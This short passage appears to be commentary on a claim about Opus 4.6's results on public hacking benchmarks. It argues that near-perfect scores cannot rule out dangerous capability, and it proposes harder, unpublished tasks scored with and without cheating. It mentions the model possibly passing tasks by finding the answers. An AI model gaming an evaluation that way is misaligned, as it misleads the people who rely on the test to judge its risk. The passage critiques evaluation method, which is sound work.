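The claim is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could pass most public hacking tasks of this kind, whether by solving them or by finding the answers. It can't show that the model was too weak to be dangerous, because a test on which a model scores nearly 100% doesn't set an upper limit on its ability. To show that, Anthropic would need to use harder, unpublished tasks and count the results both with and without cheating.
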